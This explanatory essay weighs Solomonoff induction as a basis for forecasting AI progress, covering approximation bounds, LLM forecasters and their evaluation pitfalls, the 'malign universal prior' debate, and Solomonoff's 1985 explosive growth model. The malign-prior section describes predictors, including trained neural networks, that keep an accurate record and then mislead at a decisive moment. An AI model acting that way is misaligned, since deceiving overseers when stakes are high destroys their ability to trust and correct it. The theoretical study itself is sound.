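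Wan and Mei offer some practical support for their theory. They used it to choose the worked examples placed before a question, picking those where the model had little confidence in the right answer. This improved text classification compared with picking examples where it already had high confidence in the right answer. But examples that correct a model's mistakes should help whether or not the model resembles a universal prior.

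*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues the opposite. Any good general predictor exploits visible statistical regularities, so low loss is necessary for Solomonoff-style induction but not enough to identify it. Low loss does not show that a model spreads its probability over programs in proportion to 2^−length. The present evidence fits this view better, because the DeepMind experiments show only that a network can learn a Bayesian mixture when its training data come from one, and internet text is not the output of randomly sampled programs.

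Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction would be much of a guide even if the resemblance were real. For people who build learning systems, the advice to "approximate Solomonoff induction" means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and it does not help them tell which approximation will do better in the short term. He thinks it is more useful to ask which patterns a given method favours and which data that preference suits. One study he discusses found that networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression program can shorten. He considers this interesting, but only a starting point for answering such questions.

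A language model's predictions about AI come largely from what people have written about technology, including forecasts. If its training text describes many exponential trends and few plateaus, the model may give exponentials higher probability for that reason, and calling the model an approximation to a universal prior would hide the source of those probabilities.

### Small errors on average, large ones in rare cases

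Even a network that has learned the right mixture will have learned it imperfectly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much the imperfection can matter. They suppose that the network's total log loss over a whole sequence exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits (the Greek letter eta), averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture. If the true process has prior weight w, the network's total expected squared error is at most

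1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term has the same form as the convergence bound for an exact mixture. The second comes from the approximation and grows much faster than the first as w shrinks. With η = 0.01, the terms compare as follows.

| Prior weight of the true process | Ideal term | Approximation term |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 2^−10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2^−20 | 20 | about 10,000 |
| 2^−30 | 30 | about 11 million |

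For a process of weight 2^−20, an average imperfection of a hundredth of a bit raises the bound on total squared error from about 20 to over 10,000. Squared error is summed over both outcomes, so each forecast adds at most 2, and seventy yearly forecasts add at most 140. The higher bound therefore excludes no possible result for those forecasts.

Li and Teng also prove that nobody can improve the second term by more than a constant factor. Suppose a process prints a definite sequence, and the mixture gives its opening stretch a probability of 2^−20. If the mixture's next forecasts after that opening are replaced with 50 per cent, each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only in the one sequence in a million that begins this way, so it adds at most a millionth of a bit to the average loss. An allowance of 0.01 bits is enough for more than 10,000 such replacements, and seventy would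 use less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. A network could therefore have an almost perfect training loss and still answer 50 per cent in all seventy years that matter.

The average over processes is far more reassuring. If the process is drawn from the same prior that generated the training data, the expected excess error is at most 0.69 × η, or 0.007 in this example. This is consistent with the earlier result because a process with a weight of one millionth contributes only a millionth of its error to the average.

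An unprecedented AI transition may be one of these rare processes. Suppose a network learns from thousands of technological and economic series, hardly any of which speed up because the technology has begun to improve itself. The start of a record of AI systems taking over AI research would then be very improbable under the training data, and large errors in predicting what follows would barely affect the training loss. Li and Teng add that a network trained on a finite sample may give zero probability to an event missing from the sample, which makes its log loss infinite if the event happens.

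This is a worst case, and nobody has measured either w or η for an AI transition. The proof relies on a predictor built to fail in one chosen place, and ordinary training isn't designed to produce such failures. A transition might also have a short program and a large weight, depending on the description language. But η = 0.01 is a strict standard, since over 256 symbols it allows an average excess of only 0.00004 bits per symbol. A real network's excess may well be larger.

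The choice of machine also matters more for a trained network than for the exact prior. If switching machines changes each hypothesis's length by at most c bits, using the wrong machine with exact mixtures loses about c bits. For a network trained on one machine's programs and tested on the other's, Li and Teng's bound has an additional term of order 4^c × η. If c is 20 and η is 0.01, 4^c × η is about 11 billion.

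Their theorem also suggests a remedy. The average error over a family of processes depends on the family's total weight in the training data, which a forecaster can raise by adding artificial sequences. If 1 per cent of the training sequences describe technological transitions, the terms in the bound for that family become log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 and 0.01/0.01 = 1. The bound for everything else hardly changes. But someone has to write the artificial sequences, and the network will learn that person's view of how transitions happen.

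Li and Teng disclose that they used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked and revised themselves.

### Asking a language model for hypotheses

Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, use a language model to propose hypotheses instead of making the forecast itself. They tested the idea on Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4 wrote six candidate rules per puzzle in ordinary English, such as "objects move toward center, shape and color preserved". The team then scored each rule:

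score = simplicity × accuracy

Accuracy is the fraction of cells that the rule gets right on the examples. Simplicity falls linearly with the rule's length in tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), from one for the shortest rule on the list to zero for the longest. The scores, divided by their total, are the weights in a mixture that forecasts each cell's colour.

These weights behave very differently from those of a universal prior. Rules of 20, 30 and 40 tokens get simplicity scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the second starts with half the weight of the first. Under a weight of 2^−length, it would start with less than a thousandth of the first rule's weight, even if a token counted as only one bit. The ratio between two rules' weights also depends on which other rules are in the list, which isn't the case in a universal prior. If GPT-4 adds a rule of 120 tokens, the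 first two scores become 1 and 0.9.

This score also doesn't accumulate evidence. If two equally simple rules get 90 and 80 per cent of the cells right, the odds between them are 9 to 8 after both 25 cells and 25,000. Under Bayes' rule, each cell that only one of them gets right would multiply the odds in that one's favour. A forecaster who used this score on AI data would never become confident in the better hypothesis, however long the record.

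Barber and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian model averaging, which gave the same rules equal priors and weighted each rule by how probable it made the examples. The paper presents results for three puzzles. In the third, GPT-4 wrote 20 rules instead of six.

| Puzzle | Rules | Simplicity-weighted score | Bayesian model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating column shifts | 6 | 64% | 48% |
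| Moving objects to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Alternating column shifts, more rules | 20 | 60% | 64% |

On a grid of 25 cells, the first result is a lead of four cells and the last is a deficit of one. Barber and colleagues say that their method spreads probability more evenly and is therefore better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Three puzzles are too few to establish that. Where the rules were good, spreading probability more evenly made the predictions worse. In the central cells of the second puzzle, the simplicity-weighted method gave about 81 per cent to the right colour, a loss of 0.3 bits per cell, while Bayesian averaging gave at least 96 per cent, a loss of no more than 0.06 bits.

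Caution helps more when every hypothesis is wrong, as happened with the column puzzles. GPT-4 proposed many variations on copying objects up or down, but none fully captured the rule, even when the list grew from six hypotheses to 20. Barber and colleagues accept that no scoring method can recover a rule that the language model fails to propose, and that their method is therefore not universal. The same would apply to AI forecasting. A language model can quickly suggest dozens of stories about AI progress, but they may all be variations on ones people already tell.

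A forecaster could combine a language model's suggestions with better weights. The model could write each hypothesis as a short program that gives probabilities, and the forecaster could then measure the program's length and log loss in bits, as in the comparison of four trend curves. The forecaster would again need to fix the description language before the model writes the programs.

### Simplicity in real time series

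Other researchers have asked whether real data favour simple patterns, as a universal prior assumes. Some systems show simplicity bias, meaning that they produce simple patterns often and complex ones exponentially rarely. *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series* (Dingle, Kamal and Hamzi, 2022) applies this idea to forecasting a series from the complexity of its pattern. A forecaster would first convert the measurements to symbols, such as 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall, and then estimate the complexity of each possible pattern with a compression method. The estimate sets only an upper limit on a pattern's probability, so a simple pattern may still be rare.

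Later work suggests that the bias is fragile. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) examined a formula that calculates each value from the previous one, with random disturbances. The bias appeared only for some settings of the formula, and adding measurement noise gradually erased it. In some cases, more data did not allow more confident extrapolation of a trend. METR's time horizons have errors of roughly a factor of two in each direction, so noise could easily hide any simplicity bias in records of AI progress.

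Program search has a better record on ordinary series. *Time Series Structure Discovery via Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2016) searched for short programs that describe how values at different dates vary together, and achieved very competitive prediction errors against six other methods on four datasets. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019) extended the approach to economic series. Its programs correctly indicated whether particular structures were present, and gave better forecasts than several widely used statistical methods.

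These systems search a small language designed for time series. They show that a mixture of short programs can forecast well in a carefully chosen language, but they do not test a universal one. A series also has to be long enough to reveal its structure, and eight measurements of AI progress could not even distinguish an S-curve from a broken exponential.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the most successful automatic forecasters as language models inside a program that guides them through research, with search tools and helper agents. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that the best systems use models from several companies and have them investigate different parts of a question and debate the answer. These systems do not weight hypotheses by description length.

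AI forecasting systems improved quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants.

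Some developers also report large trading profits. According to the Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the top returns among so many traders will reflect luck as well as skill. FutureSearch, a rival whose system finished fifth in the Cup, made 6 per cent on $100,000 in about three months.

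The evidence is weaker for questions about what would follow from a decision. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

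### How scores can mislead

Developers often test a system on past questions while restricting it to information from before the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the answers can still leak. If someone in 2025 tests a system on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the system can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the tester could know the outcome in 2025 only if she had already died. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset had been settled early in a similar way, and at least 10 per cent of those in another were trivial for this reason.

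Search engines can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018 and found the city's virology institute prominently listed, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic. A model may also know about events after its official training cut-off.

Live tournaments avoid most of these leaks, but an AI system can still look up human forecasts and copy them, so matching the crowd does not show independent skill. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast.

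Rankings can also be misleading when many outcomes depend on one event, because a forecaster can come first by betting everything on one result. Paleka and colleagues use the 2024 American election as an example. The problem would be especially serious for AI, since a hundred questions about AI in 2027 might nearly all depend on whether progress speeds up. A system that assumed a speedup could beat every cautious rival in one tournament and come last in the next, so the hundred questions would provide little more evidence about its skill than a single question.

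Average scores are also a poor measure of how well a system predicts rare events. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance. A system that predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the even-odds questions scores 0.125. A system that has no skill on the rare events but improves moderately on the others scores about 0.1. Li and Teng's theorem has the same implication for trained predictors, because a good average hardly limits the error in cases that carry little weight in it.

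Few tournament questions resemble a forecast of advanced AI in 2035. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, about half of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts, and 4 per cent concerned science and technology. Questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within a season. FutureSearch's system will answer questions about later dates. When Astral Codex Ten asked it whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040, it gave a probability of 7 per cent after five minutes of research. It described this as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", so its forecast about infections depended on a forecast about AI.

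## The argument that the universal prior could be manipulated

A forecaster who could run every program might still have reason to distrust the exact prior. In a 2016 blog post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the programs in the mixture contain intelligent beings, who might make false predictions on purpose to influence whoever is using the prior. Later writers call such a prior "malign". The debate has mostly taken place on the forum LessWrong, whose index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. The argument is theoretical, and no forecast is known to have been manipulated in this way.

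### From a short program to a false forecast

The argument starts from the premise that a short program can run a whole universe. The usual example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules can produce complicated patterns, including some that work as computers. Xu (*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, 2020) estimates that a suitable language could express the rules in 6 bytes, a starting pattern in 8 and instructions for reading an output in 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes.

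The next premise is that some of these universes give rise to agents with goals. Xu thinks this is likely because evolution is a simple process that should occur in many universes. But nobody has found a Game of Life pattern that evolves intelligence, and the 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess.

Agents who studied their physics long enough would discover that their universe has a short program. They would realise that anyone elsewhere who uses a universal prior gives that program some weight. The program's output depends on a rule such as "read this cell every thousand ticks". If the agents controlled the cells read under the simplest rules, they could choose what the program predicts.

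Christiano suggests that the agents would decide what to output by simulating other civilisations to find out which ones base important decisions on a universal prior, and which records they apply it to. The agents would then reproduce one of those records item by item, because the program keeps its weight as long as its output matches the record. When a prediction would inform a decision they cared about, the agents would output whatever prediction served their goals.

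Suppose a government uses the exact prior to decide whether to ban a type of AI system. A program containing agents has reproduced every measurement so far, and the agents want the system built, so the program predicts that the system will do no harm. If the system does cause harm, those observations eliminate the program, but the government has already made its decision. Agents who wanted a ban could predict a disaster instead, and the government would never find out whether they were right.

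The bounds on total error don't prevent this, since they leave room for one serious mistake at a decisive moment.

### Why the detour could be shorter

The agents have influence only if their programs hold a substantial share of the weight left after the record has eliminated the programs that don't fit it. A program that simulates aliens who imitate our data sounds much longer than one that describes the data directly. Xu answers with an analogy to a version of Python in which every letter of a command must be typed ten times. The shortest way to write most programs in this language is to type out only the command that runs a piece of text as ordinary Python, and to put everything else in that text. Simulating another universe might save bits in the same way.

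A direct description of a record kept on Earth needs the laws of our universe and a pointer, or instructions for finding the record. The pointer is long because it has to pick out one planet, one database and one way of storing bits from everything in the universe. The agents' program can have a much simpler output rule because the agents put the data where the rule reads. They need an immense amount of computation to work out what the record contains, but the universal prior does not penalize running time.

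The following comparison uses invented lengths. An event with a probability of one in a thousand counts as about ten bits.

| Bits needed for | Direct description | Through the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 100 | 100 |
| Pointer to the record | 150 | 0 |
| Simple output rule | 0 | 30 |
| The agents deciding to try, and guessing the rule | 0 | 20 |
| The agents choosing this record among all those worth influencing | 0 | 40 |
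| Total | 250 | 190 |

In this example, the description that goes through the agents is 60 bits shorter than the direct one, so it has about 10^18 times the weight and the agents control the forecast. If guessing the output rule took 80 more bits, the direct description would instead have about a million times the weight. Nobody has measured any of these lengths.

Xu argues that the agents can save bits on the choice of record. They would ignore anyone whose language requires a long description of the agents' universe, because they would have little influence there. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion civilisations use a language that suits the agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies the weight behind each by a billion to a trillion, which saves 30 to 40 bits. Participants in the debate call this the "anthropic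 update". A direct description doesn't save these bits, because the laws of physics don't single out the records that matter to decision-makers.

Xu also estimates that the observations of someone using the prior for an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information. If so, any program that reproduces them is long enough to include a universe with agents, though the shortest such program may not include one.

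For AI forecasting, the argument depends heavily on the size of the record. If the record is seventy yearly zeros and "print 0 for ever" takes ten bits, that program outweighs a 128-bit universe by a factor of 2^118. Even if the seventy bits were irregular, the toy machine's instruction to copy random input would reproduce them in 75 bits. At the program lengths Xu gives, the agents can compete only if the record is too rich for such short programs to reproduce. A forecaster creates such a record by following Hutter's advice to put all available scientific knowledge before the milestone data.

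### Whether the agents could control the output

According to Xu, a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions doesn't need extra code for the switch, unlike the rule that growth stops in 2030, which was longer than the endless rule. The agents in the program's universe choose when to start lying, and their choice follows from the same short laws as everything else there.

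*Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021) questions whether the agents could find the output at all. The program writes to a tape that nothing inside the simulated universe can read, so the agents can discover their laws of physics but not the output rule. If the rule has 80 instructions, and each could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 possible rules, and the agents have no evidence for one over another. Guessing the whole rule correctly would take about 127 bits, however intelligent the agents were.

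Christiano replies that a direct description has the same difficulty, because hardly any output rules read the data from one particular camera on Earth. The agents would be trying to make their data easy for a program to read, which the people who built the camera were not, and they could try many channels at once. He imagines experiments at unprecedented energies, messages spelled out in clumps of matter the size of stars, and a quadrillion cameras. He grants that a camera on Earth has the advantage of coming earlier in history, when less is going on in the universe, but he considers this minor.

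The critic then proposed a competing program that searches possible universes for records that matter to important decisions and prints one of them, with no agents involved. It would get the same discount as the agents, but no one would be manipulating its output. The critic estimated the program's length at about 30 bits and that of the agents' route, after one revision, at about 80, which gives the program about 10^15 times the weight. Christiano doubted that "a record that matters to an important decision" could be easier to specify than some place where agents can leave a message. He also thought the critic's one-in-a-million chance that agents would attempt this was too low.

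Christiano's first reply shows that ignorance of the output rule doesn't settle the matter, since every program needs bits to specify its output rule. But he and his critic differ by dozens of bits in their estimates of program lengths, which nobody can calculate.

### The cost of pointing at a planet

Wyeth once rejected the argument because the agents must specify our planet to imitate our record, just as a direct description must. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) now thinks the agents have an advantage. The universal prior doesn't assume that its data come from a sensor attached to a thinking being rather than from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so a direct description has to use bits to point to a planet with life. The agents only care about decision-makers, so they don't need most of those bits. Wyeth can't tell whether specifying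 the laws of the agents' universe takes more bits than this saves.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because many conditions have to hold for the agents to succeed. Their universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, since specifying a very late time may take many bits. They need enormous computing power, and they have to care about influencing other universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. Their program also loses weight whenever an important decision passes without the interference it predicted.

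Xu is less worried about the length needed to specify late times, because some very large numbers have short descriptions. Another objection is that rivals with opposite aims might cancel the agents' influence. Xu replies that weights fall so steeply with description length that a single simple universe could dominate any given decision. If a hundred universes had equal influence, the agents in each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise leave the decision to the others.

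### Agents who cannot compute the prior

To mislead a forecaster, the agents need to know roughly how the forecaster's prior will behave. But they live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the prior exactly. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that manipulation requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A reader replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. That reply applies to problems that some algorithm solves, but no algorithm computes the exact prior. The agents would have to rely on approximations without knowing how good they were.

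The reasoning is also circular. The agents choose their behaviour by predicting the forecaster, and the forecaster's prior contains the agents. Wyeth suggests that rival civilisations in computable universes may find it hard to reason about each other because they lack access to the prior. His version of the argument works best if the forecaster's universe is computable too, because the agents could then fully simulate it. But the original argument assumes that the forecaster runs the exact prior, which is impossible in a computable universe, so it has to be restated for approximations.

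Xu considers another circularity, in which every civilisation concludes that the prior is untrustworthy, so nobody uses it and the agents have nobody to influence. This protection fails if even a few civilisations start using a close approximation of the prior before they notice the problem.

### A simpler argument about simulations

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument does not depend on the universal prior. He imagines people asking a superintelligent predictor whether, ten years from now, their president will approve of having gone to war with an alien civilisation or of having given in to its demands. The people would almost certainly win the war. But the predictor reasons that simulating a moment like this takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulations for every real one, and it is probably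 in a simulation. It concludes that the most likely simulators share the aliens' values and would show it an approving president only if it recommends surrender, so it predicts that the president will approve of surrendering.

This story does not depend on program length. Matolcsi says that the universal prior replaces the number of simulations with their description lengths and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. Wei Dai, in a comment that Wyeth quotes, combines number and description length. If a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of a planet, and each has about the same description length as the original, the simulations together have a trillion times the original's weight, an advantage of about 40 bits.

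A reviewer of Xu's essay also thinks the problem is general and threatens any predictor that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and reasons well enough to work out who might be simulating it. If so, the argument is no special reason to avoid a universal prior, because an equally capable predictor built on other principles would face the same danger.

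Matolcsi thinks the people's main mistake was to ask for probabilities. A decision matters far more in the real world than in a short simulation, so they should have weighted each possibility by what was at stake. This is sensible advice for making decisions, but it doesn't correct a forecast. A forecaster could instead ask when an AI milestone will arrive, assuming that nobody is simulating the world. That is easy with a written list of hypotheses but much harder with a universal prior, because its programs aren't labelled as simulations or real worlds.

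Matolcsi concedes that the problem is unlikely to have practical consequences any time soon.

### What survives a limit on length or running time

Any prior a forecaster can use has a limit on program length, running time or both. An exhaustive search up to Xu's 128 bits would take about 10^22 years at a billion programs a second. But Christiano thinks a few tens of bits might be enough to specify a universe with agents, so a prior limited only by program length might still include some of these universes.

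A limit on running time does much more to prevent manipulation. Suppose a simulated universe has 10^20 cells and needs 10^15 ticks to evolve a civilisation. That makes 10^35 cell updates, which would take about 3 × 10^18 years on a computer doing a billion a second. A prior that stops every program after a trillion steps gives this universe no weight. The speed prior, which halves a program's weight for each doubling of its running time, would reduce its weight by about 116 bits, compared with 10 bits for a growth curve that takes a thousand steps. A short program may still be able to run a universe, but agents inside it would evolve too late to affect the forecast.

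One commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out that a time limit also excludes any program that simulates our universe. The surviving programs are shortcuts, and some could be efficient general-purpose predictors with goals of their own. Another commenter defended the limited prior because its total error relative to any program within the limits is still bounded. The first replied that a predictor with goals could wait any length of time before making a false prediction, or could lie only about options that the forecaster was unlikely to choose. The bound permits both strategies, but someone would have to show that such a predictor is short enough to compete, since it can no longer evolve from a few simple rules.

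Xu reports a related argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, that a fast program may search for another program and then run whatever it finds. The search might select a program that pursues other aims. The reviewer of Xu's essay adds that a capable reasoner could think about possible simulators in general terms without simulating them, so penalising slow programs might not help.

Xu also proposes letting precise historical data determine the universal machine as a defence. Agents would then have to simulate that history accurately to learn which language the forecaster uses. Without knowing this, they would lose the advantage of concentrating on forecasters whose language suits them. This defence would not stop agents who could coordinate across universes or simulate the history with little computation.

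The surviving concerns don't apply to the four trend curves fitted to METR's time horizons, because a curve with two to four parameters can't contain an agent that reasons. These concerns are more relevant to large trained systems. Christiano has made a similar argument about neural networks, whose training also favours some hypotheses over others in ways that people don't fully understand. A forecaster can't tell from such a system's past accuracy alone whether it would mislead them when a decision mattered, because a system that misled them only then would have the same record up to that point as one that never did.

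## Forecasting the social effects of AI

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) forecast AI and its effects on society using his judgement of the research and a small growth model, rather than computing the forecast from his own prior. He also listed five limits on predicting how a society will act, and they apply to a universal prior as much as to any other method.

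### Solomonoff's milestones

The paper has one milestone that had already passed and six still to come.

| Milestone | Meaning | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting on AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | With D, perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
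| D | A machine that can absorb almost any English text | With C, perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | Near-human problem solving in the fields a machine is designed for | A few years after C and D |
| F | The capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years from the start of the growth model |

If "a few years" means three, these figures put Milestone F between 2004 and 2058. Nearly all of that spread comes from Milestone B, which Solomonoff considered the most critical bottleneck. Few people were working on general theories, and commercial success elsewhere in AI was drawing graduate students away.

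Solomonoff gave date ranges without probabilities, so nobody can calculate the forecast's log loss, but we can check the order of events. Language models can now read almost any English text, which is roughly his Milestone D, but the field still has no accepted general theory of problem solving, which he expected to come first.

### A growth model that reaches infinity

To get to Milestone G, Solomonoff assumed that AI systems would join the researchers who make computing cheaper. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Then

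dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The community grows by the amount the spending buys, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, A, to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years.

Differentiating the first equation gives d²c/dt² = R × dx/dt. The second equation makes dx/dt equal to A × c × x, and R × x is just dc/dt, so

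d²c/dt² = A × c × dc/dt

The right-hand side is the rate of change of A × c²/2. Integrating both sides, with dc/dt = R when c = 1, gives

dc/dt = A × (c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, its growth rate depends on c², and c becomes infinite in finite time for any positive R. The time this takes is the integral of 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. Solomonoff's printed times are all about a tenth of a year too long, which doesn't affect his argument.

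| R | Years to infinity, recomputed | Years as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 21.51 |

Solomonoff's own forecast used R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so a community of 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, that would fall to about $100 million after forty years, and $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of a community. With these figures, the model starts in 2025 and reaches infinity in 2036. In an afterthought, he wrote that the hardware estimate might be 3 to 10 times too low, which would add 6 to 13 years, but that he might have overestimated the size of machine needed by at least the same factor.

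Most of the growth comes at the end. With R = 0.1, the community doubles in 5.3 years, grows tenfold in 9.8 and a hundredfold in 10.9. By then the price of computing is halving every two weeks, which is hard to imagine for any manufactured product.

Solomonoff thought his equations would break down near the point where they reach infinity, probably because computing prices would stop falling so fast, but that growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely first. His main social forecast follows from that factor. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, all products of the previous century, arriving in a single year. He doubted that people would use so many advances well, since they had used nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it.

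Growth models often run to infinity in this way. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, considers knowledge X that grows according to dX/dt = g × X^φ. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, and X becomes infinite in finite time if φ is larger. Solomonoff's equation approaches φ = 2. Sandberg notes that economists tend to choose equations that rule out such explosions, and he objects that a model can describe growth well until some factor outside it takes over. For example, a 1960 model by von Foerster fitted past growth in world population. According to Slate Star Codex's *1960*, the model reached an infinite population in 2026, give or take a few years. Actual growth departed from that kind of curve in the 1970s.

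### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Solomonoff's explosion depends on the assumption that research on computing never gets harder. In his model, a research community of constant size halves the price of computing every four years forever. The amount of computing a dollar buys therefore grows exponentially even without feedback, and any feedback from cheaper computing to more researchers, however weak, turns that growth into an explosion.

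In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. Their feedback loop works mainly through algorithms, whereas Solomonoff's worked through hardware prices. When AI systems improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, research effort rises by some percentage, and they estimate that algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by the same percentage. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. Progress keeps accelerating only if each point leads to more than one further point, so each point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

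The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude gave them no productivity gain at the start of that range, the fourfold gain works out to 9 per cent per point. A rate of 15 per cent per point would have compounded to more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same range.

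The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also list Anson Ho's estimate of a tenfold yearly gain across the whole of AI development. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note on the paper (METR, 2026) and do not rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

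The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on such agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude's share of the code at Anthropic went from under 5 per cent to 80 per cent. But these figures measure how much researchers use AI, which could rise sharply without speeding up progress much.

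In one direct test, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made this training 33 times faster, and The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If this comparison is right, the agents' contribution may level off quickly.

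The social effects also depend on which capabilities accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, in which case the effect on the economy would be small. Even within AI research, one slow step can limit overall progress. If two steps each use half the computing, cutting one step's use a thousandfold reduces the total by only about half.

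Public opposition can also slow AI development. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In Solomonoff's model, such opposition could hardly matter, because cutting spending tenfold only delays the infinity point from 11 years away to 21. In a model with diminishing returns and bottlenecks, the same opposition might prevent an acceleration.

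A universal prior would include both kinds of model. Their programs may differ by little more than an exponent, so description length gives only a weak reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires measurements of the feedback.

### Limits on predicting what a society will do

Solomonoff hoped that very intelligent machines would predict the results of social decisions, so that people could choose less blindly. He saw five obstacles.

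Because the universal prior is incomputable, a forecaster may not have the best model and can never be sure that a longer search wouldn't find a much better one. A forecaster can also run out of computing power. Solomonoff expected both problems to ease by Milestone G, but by then the society he wanted to predict would include the new machines and their inventions, so the forecasting task would grow as the forecaster's abilities did.

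Quantum mechanics makes some events random. A universal prior can give these events the right probabilities, but it still loses one bit on every fair coin toss. Nobody knows how often quantum randomness determines a social outcome, and forecasters of AI's effects have more pressing sources of error.

People can also bias a forecast by choosing what data to supply. Suppose ten companies replace some of their staff with AI, and six grow while four close. A forecaster who hears only about the survivors sees six successes in six attempts, and Laplace's rule gives the next company a 7/8 chance of growing. With all ten companies included, the chance is 7/12. A universal prior includes hypotheses in which somebody has filtered the data, but the six successes alone are little evidence for them. Solomonoff thought independent access to all available information would reduce the problem. He added that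 people can inadvertently bias the answer by how they define the question.

The remaining obstacle, which he considered very important for social forecasts, is that publishing a forecast can change what happens.

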